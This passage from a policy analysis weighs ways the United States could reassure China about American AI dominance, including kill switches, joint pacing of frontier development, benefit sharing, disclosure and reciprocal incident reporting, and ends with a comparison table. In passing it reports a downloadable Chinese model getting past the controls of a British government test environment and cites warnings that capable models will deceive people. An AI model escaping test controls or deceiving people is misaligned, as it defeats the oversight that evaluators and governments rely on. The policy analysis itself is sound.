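A power switch would not need governments to enforce it, but a false alarm would be much more dangerous. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year has nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one in a decade. China, or anyone who wanted to cripple the American military, would have a reason to cause a false alarm. Patell and Guest think that forging a properly authenticated message would be hard, but that fooling a radar or a seismic sensor might be easier. An override would protect against mistakes, but an American government planning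 an attack could use it too. If the switch were triggered by mistake, locking the data centres for a month would do less damage than destroying them, but it would also be a weaker penalty.

China may not need American consent for a crude version of this. Patell and Guest note that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, may already have given China a manual switch inside American infrastructure. Washington sees that as sabotage, and few Americans would find it stabilising.

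### A balance of capability

All the measures described so far are meant to make American dominance safe for China. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather preserve a balance of AI capability so that nobody becomes dominant. Beijing would then have less need to trust American intentions, because it could rely on its own systems.

Brundage and Werner think something close to this will happen anyway. They argue that China has enough skilled engineers and that export controls can delay its access to computing power but not prevent it. More computing power also brings diminishing returns, so ten times as much gives far less than ten times the performance. If they are right, Chinese leaders can safely wait. But they wrote in April 2025, before American companies reported that AI was doing a substantial share of their research, and a lead that compounds could outweigh diminishing returns.

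Deliberately keeping a balance would require the United States to slow down or help China speed up, and current policy does neither. Anthropic argues instead, in an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be catastrophic won't accept parity as safe, because China could then pull ahead within a year.

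### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, mainly because AI was starting to automate AI research. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

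The letter's reasoning applies to countries as well as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that progress may have to slow, but that no laboratory can slow down alone. Bessent said the same about the United States on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

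The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September summit, gave the most detailed plan for getting started. It proposed an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI, and a statement by both presidents. The summit produced the incident channel and a date for more talks, but neither government promised to slow down.

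In a later report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested using the same dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare for verification. But the package also aims to extend the American lead, partly to "increase US leverage", according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The lead might allow more time for safety work, but Chinese officials would reasonably ask how the United States intended to use that leverage.

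Beijing has been hostile to slowdown proposals from American executives. *China Daily* compared the proposals to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Chinese government does worry about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks that same weekend, including a threat to the regime. But this worry doesn't mean that Beijing will accept an American timetable.

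Who gained from an agreement would depend on its details. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. China would then need 18 months to reach the current American level, so a rule that looks fair would preserve the American lead for twice as long. Under a ceiling on the size of training runs, the United States would stop at the ceiling while China caught up. Beijing should therefore prefer a ceiling, and Americans who want to keep their lead should prefer a slowdown.

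Joint pacing is still the proposal that depends least on the United States behaving well once it is dominant, because it would start before then. Each side could also punish cheating by speeding up again, though that threat would deter much less once one side was far ahead.

### Sharing the benefits

If Chinese people gain from American AI, their leaders have less reason to want it stopped. Sharing vaccine recipes or models that anyone can download provides more reassurance than offering remote access to a model, because no president can take them back. Washington can cut off remote access within days, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June. Brundage had already noted that a country can hardly prove it will keep a promise of long-term access to AI over the cloud.

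Shared ownership might be better. Brundage and Werner point to Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States helped found in 1964. Its members owned it jointly, so they had more say than customers would have. A jointly owned AI service for medicine, for example, could run on servers in several countries. But Washington would have to exclude dangerous abilities, and the more it excluded, the less the service would support China's right to develop.

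Benefit sharing also does not reduce the threat, because a government could give China a cure for cancer and still build weapons to find Chinese submarines.

### What Chinese experts want American companies to disclose

Liu Chong, who studies arms control at CICIR, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, wants American companies to disclose the risks of their AI. Liu (2024) argued in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* that if Moscow and Washington could agree on a framework during the Cold War, China and the United States still could.

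Chinese state television published a harsher version shortly before the September talks. It asked why the United States wanted China to restrict its models and disclose their risks before Washington had investigated its own companies, published the rules it applies to them and had outsiders audit them. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already done much of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028. But in September the federal government was still keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret.

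Disclosure would be easy to begin. Helen Toner of Georgetown, a former OpenAI board member, thinks Americans could influence China a good deal simply by honestly showing what they observe and how they respond. The Center for American Progress suggests a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack where Chinese officials could ask questions. This could help them recognise an accident, but it would reveal little about American war plans. A company could also stop disclosing whenever the law allowed.

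### Does reassurance concede too much?

Many Americans would object to most of these proposals as concessions to a rival. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding war is in America's own interest. This reasoning has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* similarly argues that working with China on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession".

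This reply works for measures such as briefing China on an accident, which would require the United States to give up very little. It fails for larger ones, such as keeping half of America's chips abroad. That would be a huge concession whatever the motive, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that the United States should accept anything like that. Even an option that Washington never intends to use has some value in bargaining, because others must take it into account.

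A related worry, which Patell and Guest take seriously, is that one promise will lead to demands for more. If Washington found a reliable way to bind itself, Beijing could try to make it do so on other matters, and threatening data centres would look like a good way to get results. The best protection is to use mechanisms that fit only one promise. For example, a drone that can't fly over the mainland can't guarantee lower tariffs, whereas chips in escrow could serve as security for any demand. Offering restraint before Beijing threatened anything would also help.

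A promise to leave the Chinese Communist Party alone if it keeps the peace can strengthen deterrence, though critics may fear that such reassurance weakens it. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War strategist, pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. A threat to punish an attack on Taiwan has little force if Chinese leaders expect the United States to destroy their government anyway.

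Some commitments would weaken deterrence. A no-first-strike policy would rule out trying to destroy China's nuclear missiles early in a war, an option that some American planners value and that allies such as Japan may count on. Locked weapons might fail when Americans needed them. Brundage accepts that an army might be unwilling to give up as much flexibility as proving itself benign would require.

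### The case for reciprocal steps

The objection with the most political force is that China would offer nothing in return, and for several of the measures it is fair. But it doesn't apply to steps that would help Americans whatever China did. The Center for American Progress cites publishing research on how to keep AI under control. Even if Chinese companies used that research and gave nothing back, Americans would face fewer runaway Chinese models.

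Reciprocity makes sense for steps that require the United States to give up more. Brundage suggests sharing information a little at a time, with each side waiting for the other to respond. If China took the information and offered none, Washington could stop after a small loss. A president could also defend an exchange at home more easily than a one-sided concession. Bessent has said that he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times. Patell and Guest add that other countries that might develop powerful AI should be able to make such commitments too, and that some stronger mechanisms may be available only as part of an agreement.

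China could offer to share what it learns from safety incidents and to test its open models more thoroughly before release. NDTV's *Explained* reports one such incident from this summer, in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got past the controls on a British government test environment. China's official AI safety framework has included loss of control since 2024, so the country already has a basis for such measures. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from prominent Chinese scientists, including one from Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Such warnings suggest that safety measures would have supporters in China, but not that Xi would make concessions to get them.

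An exchange might begin with incident reports. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to alert each other. Next, the Americans could explain the Hugging Face attack and the Chinese could explain Kimi K3. Later steps could deal with intentions. For example, Washington could promise not to attempt a disarming strike, and Beijing could promise not to attack or sabotage data centres. Both promises would be hard to check, but each would address something the other side fears.

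The steps should match in value rather than in kind, since the two countries fear different things. Each side should also forgive an occasional failure. If each side answered every missed report by withholding one of its own, a delay like OpenAI's in July could end the exchange.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up. But that closeness also helps make commitments reciprocal, because China can respond to a broken promise by withholding something in return. If the United States became dominant, China might have very little left to withhold, which is a reason to start early with the commitments that are hardest to reverse.

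The table gives a rough verdict on each proposal from Beijing's side.

| Proposal | Can Beijing observe it? | Is it costly to reverse? | Would it outlast a government? | Would it hold under American dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The public text, but not secret models | Slightly | Perhaps | No |
| More congressional control of first strikes and covert action | The law, but not whether presidents obey it | Yes, politically | Probably | Weakly |
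| Less secrecy for AI-derived weapons | The rules, but not the weapons | Only if Congress makes it law | Only if Congress makes it law | Weakly |
| No-first-strike policy | The text, but a breach only when it happens | Slightly | No | No |
| American chips in a third country | Yes | Yes, up to the value of the chips | Yes, while the chips stay there | Doubtful |
| Weapons that can only respond to attack | Only with very intrusive inspection | Yes, if replacements take years | Yes | Only if they make up most of the arsenal |
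| Automatic penalties | Only with very intrusive inspection | Yes, if there is no override | Yes | Only if Washington can't bypass them |
| Balance of AI capability | Partly | No, the leader can speed up | Doubtful | It fails if dominance arrives |
| Joint pacing | Fairly well for very large training runs | Yes, while China can speed up too | Doubtful | No, but it could delay dominance |
| Shared benefits | Yes | Impossible for published work, easy for remote access | Published work would | Published work would, but the threat would remain |
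| Risk disclosure by companies | Partly | Slightly | Where the law requires it | No |
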